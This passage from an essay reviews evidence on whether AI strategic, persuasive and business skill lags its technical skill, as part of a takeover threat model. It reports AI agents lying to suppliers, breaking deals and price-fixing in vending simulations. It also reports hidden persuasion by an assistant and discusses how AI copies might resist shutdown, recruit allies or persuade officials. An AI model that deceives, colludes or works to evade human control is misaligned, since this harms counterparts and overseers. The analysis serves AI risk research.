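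The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised the problem in 27.9% of cases, and the top eight averaged 17.8%. The same models could explain the relevant ideas when asked directly, and once the leading models had recognised a problem, they met more than 80% of the criteria for a good answer. This suggests that they failed mostly because they didn't recognise the problem. They also noticed different things, and at least one of the top eight passed in 50.7% of cases. A team of models might therefore miss less if it could tell which member was right.

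Maloo marks answers against an expert's reading of each case, which doesn't show how many professionals would have spotted the same thing. Some of those readings are open to dispute, since a short deadline, for example, may be routine pressure. GPT-6 Astra should beat Opus 4.6 in 92% of Clocktower games, so Opus 4.6's scores probably understate what late-2026 models can do.

If the weakness persists, it would matter for only part of a takeover attempt. An AI trying to gain power would already know it had opponents, but it would still have to notice when a seemingly routine request from a ministry was the start of a coalition against it.

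### Cheap models, short games and fixed rules

The choice of model can make AI look much weaker than it is. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) compared seven inexpensive models with three simple fixed-strategy programs at a card game of auctions, hidden offers and bluffs. The best program ranked above six of the seven models, some of which bid against themselves or started trades with no money. But the models ran at low reasoning effort, and their results varied widely. When each model faced three of the programs, Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its games and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 7%.

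Other features of games make AI look stronger. A Cattle Trade game lasts 50 to 60 turns, which is long for such a test, and Payne's crises lasted at most 40. A political plan may have to last for years, long enough for old promises to cause trouble. The rules of a game also fix the players, the possible moves and what counts as winning. A politician who is losing may be able to bring in a new ally, postpone the vote or persuade people that the contest was about something else.

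Training on such games could also make AI look stronger than it is. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on three social games. Its win rate against a much stronger model rose from 33% to 81% on those games, but only from 39% to 54% on three games it hadn't practised. So if developers train models on games like those in the benchmarks, scores could rise much faster than political skill.

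## Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary life

Most opponents in those games were other AI models. Persuasion experiments use people who already have opinions, and researchers learn within minutes whether an attempt worked. AI now persuades people better than expert humans do in these experiments, but it has had little visible effect outside them so far.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. They preregistered all four, committing to a plan before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. A typical chat had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants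 whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved the average rating, compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
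| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | A prompt telling it to rely on information | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

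The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their old conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points in that experiment.

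The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, it tied with coached debaters who were among the best in the world (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its advantage therefore came from how much it could write.

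The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The average gift was 6.6 pence higher after talking with a canvasser than after an unrelated chat, and 21.3 pence higher after talking with the AI. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to many persuasion tests.

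Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect of either on donations.

### Advertisements, facts and training

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The first compared AI with ordinary campaign advertisements. Some participants watched a short video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents, while others chatted with one of four AI models that argued for the same policy. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points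 and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement, but the 5.9 is an adjusted figure from an earlier study because a technical fault had left the video blank. The second experiment tested newer models and had no advertisements.

The chatbots had far more time to make their case, typically writing 614 words, while a one-minute video has room for perhaps 150 spoken ones. So the result is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that AI argues better than the people who write advertisements. It does suggest fast progress, since an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found no significant difference between how persuasive Claude 3.5 and humans were.

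Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it gets more facts into a conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, but also gave it less room to answer objections, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the facts. Chen and colleagues found that telling models to rely on information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. More information evidently helps some models a good deal, but not all of them.

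In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. A deceptive AI would therefore lose little by lying in a 14-minute chat. It might lose more in a long relationship, where people have time to find out.

Developers can also train this skill directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study, run with several universities, of more than 76,000 people. Further training on examples of persuasive conversations made a small open model at least as persuasive as much larger frontier models. Methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Premise 3, that such skills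 are hard to train, is therefore false for short persuasive conversations.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk about a topic the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant, and one of them also had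 a single conversation at the end with an AI that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effect of the stealth persuasion is equivalent to about 1 percentage point of support, which could easily be chance, and the effect of the open conversation to about 21 points.

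Velez and colleagues tried to make stealth persuasion easy by choosing basic income, a topic that few people have firm views on and that comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. Even so, only a third of the group had encountered the argument after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone, but 40% of the group never encountered it.

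This rarity explains only a small part of the gap. Among people who heard the argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. That is twice as large, but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as people whose conversations offered few, but they were not persuaded any more than the others.

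Timing may explain part of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people might have encountered the stealth argument weeks before the final survey. Among those with an opening for it in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of encountering the argument was 0.14, though this group may differ from the others in ways that also affect the result. Since most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments disappeared within months, the immediate effect of 0.36 would probably shrink too.

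### Attention and willingness to listen

The other likely cause is that people paid less attention to basic income in the stealth conversations. In a typical stealth conversation that raised it, the sentences mentioning it totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in an open one. Someone who has asked for help with a household budget can also skip over a remark about government policy that someone in an open conversation would have to respond to.

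A smaller test on the same platform supports this explanation. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the assistant and, for some of them, secretly instructed it to present social media favourably. Those users' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So hidden persuasion can work, and its effect can last for weeks, when people have a reason to think about the topic.

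People may also listen to an AI less defensively than to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assumed an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

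Persuasion can also make people less willing to listen. Users in the stealth group were more likely to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The effects were small, at about 0.12 standard deviations, but the persuasion was also mild. If a company or an AI pushed harder, it might gain more influence in each conversation, but users might talk to the assistant less often.

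For mass persuasion, reaching people may therefore matter more than arguing well. Simon argues this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), citing an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far smaller than one would expect given that AI can write hundreds of words for almost nothing.

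### Missing skill, missing use or missing measurement

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) uses the gap between experiments and ordinary life to ask whether AI's progress on checkable tasks will extend to "fuzzy" (hard-to-check) ones. Persuasion is a rare fuzzy task on which researchers have test scores and can also look for effects in the world. If AI scores very well on persuasion tests but changes little outside them, high scores on other fuzzy tasks, such as the less checkable parts of AI research, may be equally misleading.

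Tadepalli finds almost no effects of AI persuasion outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats did about four points better than their polling in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. None of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

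The election result is weak evidence about AI's skill. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections, and Republicans might have done worse without the AI advertisements. The chatbots could also have been very persuasive without anyone noticing. If they had moved everyone who replied by the 21 points that Velez and colleagues found for an open conversation, a reply rate of 1.7% means that support among all the targeted voters would have risen by less than 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from a polling error of four points.

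Tadepalli could fairly answer that getting people to reply is part of persuasion, and that a human canvasser also has to keep people from shutting the door. But there is no human reply rate to compare with the chatbots' 1.7%, which would be a good result if volunteers texting the same voters had got 1% and a bad one if they had got 10%. A campaign could make the comparison by randomly assigning voters to human or AI canvassers and counting both replies and changes of mind.

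The record of influence operations is also limited because it includes only operations that somebody caught, and because OpenAI's first report is from 2024, when models were much weaker. But at least one covert attempt worked on real people. Linch describes a test in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o argue on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Its accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. Earlier, when OpenAI paid people to rate the same model's arguments, it did better than only about 78% of human writers. The Reddit test suggests that experiments can understate AI's ability, partly because the model was free to lie about who it was. But people on that forum have asked for an argument, so this test, like the experiments, didn't require the model to get people's attention.

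Linch estimates AI's persuasive ability using a wide definition of persuasion that includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what people think others believe. The scale has four levels: the median human, the median professional doing their job, the best humans (such as Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy), and the superhuman. In October 2026 Linch placed AI between the median human and the median professional, giving more weight to its small effect on the world than to the experiments. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026), Linch rates AI between the median professional and the best humans in experiments, but still between the median human and the median professional in the world.

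The main new evidence for the lower rating is that people who persuade for a living seem to use AI about as much as other office workers do, and far less than programmers. This is better evidence than the polls, because a sales team can measure its revenue and has good reason to adopt a tool that raises it. But firms may be slow to change how they sell, or may fear that customers will resent talking to a machine. Low use would also leave few real-world results to measure, so it doesn't clearly show whether AI lacks the skill or firms just aren't using it.

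It seems most likely that AI can win an argument with someone who is listening, and that nobody has measured well whether it can get people to listen. The absence of persuasive effects in ordinary life is therefore weak evidence about whether progress on easily checked tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check. The chat experiments aren't a clean test either, because persuasion measured by opinion ratings is itself quick to check, and pretraining includes an enormous amount of human argument.

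Predictions also differ on whether superhuman persuasion will arrive before other advanced AI capabilities. Tadepalli quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as expecting in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, the opposite of what the lag argument implies. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely than before that superhuman persuasion will precede fully automated AI research.

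### From opinions to political power

Changing an opinion is only a small part of political influence. But an AI might need to change many opinions if its takeover depended on overcoming a public backlash, for example by turning voters against limits on AI. The experiments, which are most directly relevant to this task, suggest that AI could be good at persuading people who chose to discuss the subject, but that subtle remarks in other conversations would achieve little, even over eight weeks.

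An AI that still depended on people for electricity, chips or permits would need their trust for years. Researchers have barely measured such long-term trust. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were all strangers to the people they spoke to, and friends or trusted advisers may do better. On Velez and colleagues' platform, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before any persuasion began. People who trusted the assistant at that point seemed to change their views more under stealth persuasion than others did (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance.

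An AI adviser would also have less trouble getting attention. A minister who asks an AI about tomorrow's decision has raised the topic and wants an answer, so the exchange is closer to the open conversation than to a stray remark about basic income. Questioning the advice may not be enough to check it. MIT Sloan, the management school, describes research in which a language model responded to professionals' challenges by affirming their comments and appealing to a sense of partnership. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that an AI could also influence an official's allies, constituents and sources of information. Human experts already advise politicians on subjects the politicians don't fully understand, and governments cope by hearing from several experts, but this works less well if every adviser relies on the same AI.

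Holding a coalition together takes other skills as well. The members want different things, watch what the others receive and may leave if they expect the rest to leave. Linch counts this as persuasion and gives the example of convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup, which can become true if enough generals believe it. A persuader who tells each member something different risks being found out when they talk to each other. None of the persuasion experiments involved a group whose members could do that. The closest evidence comes from games such as Diplomacy and the simplified Risk, where alliances last for hours at most and nobody loses a job or goes to prison when one collapses.

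Some routes to takeover might also need an official to act at personal risk, by ignoring an order or concealing a problem. Suppose the official gains G if the act succeeds and loses L if it fails. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance of success, p, satisfies

p > L / (G + L).

If the loss would be nine times the gain, the official has to be more than 90% confident for the risk to be worth taking. A 13-point rise in confidence would therefore change the decision if it started from 80%, but not if it started from 50%. This makes an average shift in opinion a poor guide to how many people would take such a risk, and their willingness to give up part of a £1 bonus doesn't show it either. Failing to persuade an official is also worse for the persuader than having a voter ignore a text message, because the official can report the request.

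## Running a business or project over weeks and months

Persuasion experiments mostly end after one conversation, but an AI that runs a business has to deal with the results of its earlier promises. If it gives one customer a discount, the next has a reason to ask for one. Trials in which AI agents manage money, suppliers, customers or rivals are therefore the closest existing tests of long-term strategy.

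### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers on the office messaging system. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

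Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. When tungsten cubes became an office fad, Claudius sold them at a loss. Employees talked it into giving out discount codes and free goods. One of them questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering codes, but it was offering them again within days.

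Other failures had little to do with business sense. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

By December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) had largely ended the loss-making weeks, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had software for tracking customers, a browser for comparing suppliers, and stock records that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

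Giving Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash also miscalculated how far revenue was from a $15,000 target. With revenue at $2,649.20, it put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

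The shop improved much more with honest customers than with people who were trying to trick it. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash welcomed the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose and collect it if the price fell. Suppliers were quoting between $0.50 and $0.80, so the shop could lose or gain about $60 and would earn nothing for taking the risk. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. In another case, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the AI manager. Claudius believed it and later announced that a human employee had been elected chief executive.

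| Failure | Examples from the shop | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or losing the thread | An imaginary payment account; discounts that came back within days; nights of mystical chat | Customer records, reminders, firmer prompts |
| Poor arithmetic or planning | Cubes priced without research; a wrong revenue gap | Visible costs, compulsory price checks |
| Being talked into bad deals | Free goods; the onion contract; the false vote | Firmer prompts, but only partly |
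| Choosing the wrong goal | Pleasing customers at the shop's expense | Firmer prompts, but only partly; the AI manager helped little |

Lost notes and arithmetic errors would also ruin a long software project. The only failures here that are clearly social or strategic are being talked into bad deals and choosing the wrong goal, and better tools helped least with these. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training models to be helpful, which made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, the cause is the same accommodating habit that held AI agents back in the simplified game of Risk.

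The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions at the same time. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, also grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try, and they found new ways to get things for free.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the job, which makes it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current benchmark, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. This second version adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a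 day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model can see only the most recent ones, so it has to rely on notes and reminders for the rest.

In the newest test, from the summer of 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 went much further, breaking 11 agreements while pretending to cooperate and lying to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

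Claudius could hardly refuse a discount in 2025, and little more than a year later another Claude model was deceiving its rivals for profit. That is a large change in behaviour, given that social skill should be slow to train. It is less clear that the deception was good strategy. The benchmark counts only money, so it doesn't penalize price-fixing, for which the owners of a real company could be prosecuted. The rivals were also other models, and a trader who had broken 11 agreements under its own name would struggle to find anyone willing to make another.

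Newer models aren't always better at running a business. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. The best scores are still far below what Andon Labs thinks is possible. It estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, more than five times what Opus 5 ended with. But the estimate is for a machine without AI competitors, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

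Andon Labs has also tested two AI agents, Luna and Mona, as managers of real shops. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, and that it closes business deals, hosts events and accepts promotional offers. Mona lost money on one event in return for publicity. That could be a sensible investment or another case of an agent being talked into a bad deal, and only later sales could show which. The sales figure doesn't show how well Mona manages the shop either, because it leaves out costs and there is no human manager of a similar shop to compare Mona with.

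### How long a task can AI finish?

Long technical work has a much better yardstick. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that the agent finishes a task of human length t is

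P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here h is the time horizon, and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so the horizon is the length of task the agent finishes half the time. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success, which is always shorter. If k is 1, it is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

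METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold a year. If that continued, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) about 20 months after it reached week-long tasks.

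The exact lengths are uncertain. Understanding AI, a newsletter, pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left too few failures to show where its limit was. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who carried it out, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

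The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated horizon of one 40-hour week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that multiplying the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

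### A long program and a long plan

Long programming tasks can require some of the same skills as strategy, but they leave out several of its difficulties. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, and an agent has to remember what it has tried and change its approach. The bugs don't adapt to what the agent does, and the agent can run the tests after every change and go back to yesterday's version if today's is worse. A company that has insulted its main supplier can't undo the insult, and the supplier may already be talking to a competitor. The goal in software also stays fixed during the work, whereas a strategist may discover halfway through that the original goal is no longer worth pursuing.

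Calendar time can also overstate how long a task is. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because someone could split them up and solve each separately. By that standard, a simulated year of selling drinks is much shorter than it sounds. Most of it consists of ordering, restocking and repricing, and an early mistake affects later months only through the bank balance and relations with suppliers. No published trial seems to have given an AI a plan whose early steps are worth taking only for what they make possible a year later.

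METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real jobs, which usually involve other people and have no automatic score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running tests on it. METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans also come from people new to the project. An experienced employee would often be faster, so a task that METR counts as a week of work may take the person whose job it is only a few days.

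### Messy work at the end of 2026

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own research work with METR horizons extrapolated from models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models of September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is partly due to the companies' data covering less capable models. When Naam compared models of equal ability, the ratios were 33 and 41.

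But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a quarter of the jobs researchers gave to AI were impossible or too vague for anyone, no agent could succeed at 80% of them, however short the jobs were. METR's tasks avoid this problem because they are well specified by design. Some of the gap must therefore come from the work rather than the AI. The comparison would be much easier to interpret if OpenAI had also measured how often its own researchers succeed at the same jobs.

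Epoch AI ran a more direct check in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general ability. This is good evidence that the models with the best benchmark scores aren't yet satisfactory colleagues at a research organisation. But a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the models came to the standard, and Epoch's work involves few opponents.

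METR's new tasks came closer to testing judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist whose prediction about forecasting came up earlier, said these results didn't surprise him. Both tasks require a sense of what is worth doing, which a strategist also needs, but neither involves a rival.

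The most relevant evidence is METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which drew on information about how AI companies use agents internally. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment or anticipating what an adversary would do. We would expect this pattern if strategic skill lags technical skill, and METR has unusually good access to the companies.

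Choosing the wrong goal also remains a problem in the newest models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and tends to expand the job beyond what was asked. Mowshowitz had thought that AI was past such failures. This is one reviewer's verdict, backed by mostly negative reactions from users, but it suggests that a model can gain technical skill while getting worse at judging what the work is for.

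### Slower progress or less measurement

All of this shows that AI is now weaker at messy and strategic work than at tidy technical work. The lag argument also needs to know how fast each is improving, and the difference this makes is large. Suppose two horizons both double every D months, and one is r times shorter than the other. The shorter one then trails by

D · log₂(r) months.

If the time horizons for tidy tasks and messy research work both double every 3.6 months, as METR's figure implies, Naam's ratio of 33 puts messy work about 18 months behind. If the messy horizon doubled only half as fast, it would take about three years to reach today's tidy level, and by then the tidy horizon would be about 1,000 times longer than it is now. Today's gap could therefore mean a short delay or one that keeps growing.

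Evidence on the rates of improvement is thin and mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels, which favours a fixed delay. Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which favours a widening gap. But that finding covers four months of technical research at one company, so it is better evidence about messiness than about strategy. Project Vend went from regular losses to mostly profitable weeks in well under a year, though with new tools.

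Researchers have measured strategic skill less than technical skill. METR's series on technical tasks covers models from 2019 onwards. Vending-Bench changed its rules between versions, and in the latest competition each model's score also depended on which rivals it faced. Standards for general AI also tend to leave out strategic or social skill. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, under a definition that covers intellectual work on a computer and explicitly excludes interacting with other people.

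So models are weak at long-horizon strategy now, but it is still only a plausible guess that they are improving at it more slowly than at technical work. Andon Labs could test this fairly cheaply by running every new model through the same simulated year, with the same tools and rivals, and by paying experienced shopkeepers to play it too. Its $63,000 figure is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, and nobody appears to have checked whether people would find that strategy.

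## Whether speed and many copies can replace better judgment

An AI that gives too many discounts is a poor shopkeeper, but a company can run thousands of copies of it, each working around the clock and much faster than a person. Premise 5 of the lag argument is that speed and numbers would not make up for weak strategic and social skill. The premise is false if an AI could win by trying more plans than its opponents, thinking longer about each move or acting in more places at once.

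*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises the book's three ways in which a mind could far surpass a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves by adding members or organising them better. It is especially good at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, and it need not be any faster than a human.

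During the lag, AI would be weak at strategy but could run fast and in many copies. To take over, it would only have to beat the people trying to stop it. It would not have to be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and it would not be one. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, such a system has to vastly outperform every current one "across many very general domains", so a huge team that excelled only at mathematics would not qualify.

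### Several hundred million ordinary workers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI with merely human-level ability could overpower humanity if there were enough of it. He imagines an AI that can do roughly anything a person can do while working remotely, and assumes that training it takes far more computing power than running it. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in his example, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that went into training could therefore run the AI for

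10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and over 5% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky compares a large number of AIs to a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even if none of them were geniuses. He argues that so many AIs would probably find a way to protect themselves against humans switching off the servers, for instance by recruiting human allies. He also doubts that competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because they might all coordinate against people.

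These answers rely on abilities the lag argument expects AI to be bad at. Recruiting allies takes social skill, and waiting for the right moment to act takes strategic judgment. Karnofsky can assume both because the AI he describes is as good at them as a person. His argument therefore suggests that ordinary strategic skill could be enough if many copies had it, not that numbers can replace that skill.

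Comparing the copies to the population of another planet also overstates their strategic ability. A population of 300 million people would include about 300 one-in-a-million strategists who could lead the others, while 300 million copies of a mediocre strategist would include none.

Recent estimates of the number of copies are of the same order of magnitude as Karnofsky's, but they cover the whole world rather than one developer. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million agents running the most capable models at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that these agents, working nonstop, would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

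Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. If each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, the same hardware would have run about 1.2 million copies. All these figures count hours of work on tasks that AI can already do, and don't measure how good a hundred million agents would be at politics.

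### 440 years of work in 88 hours

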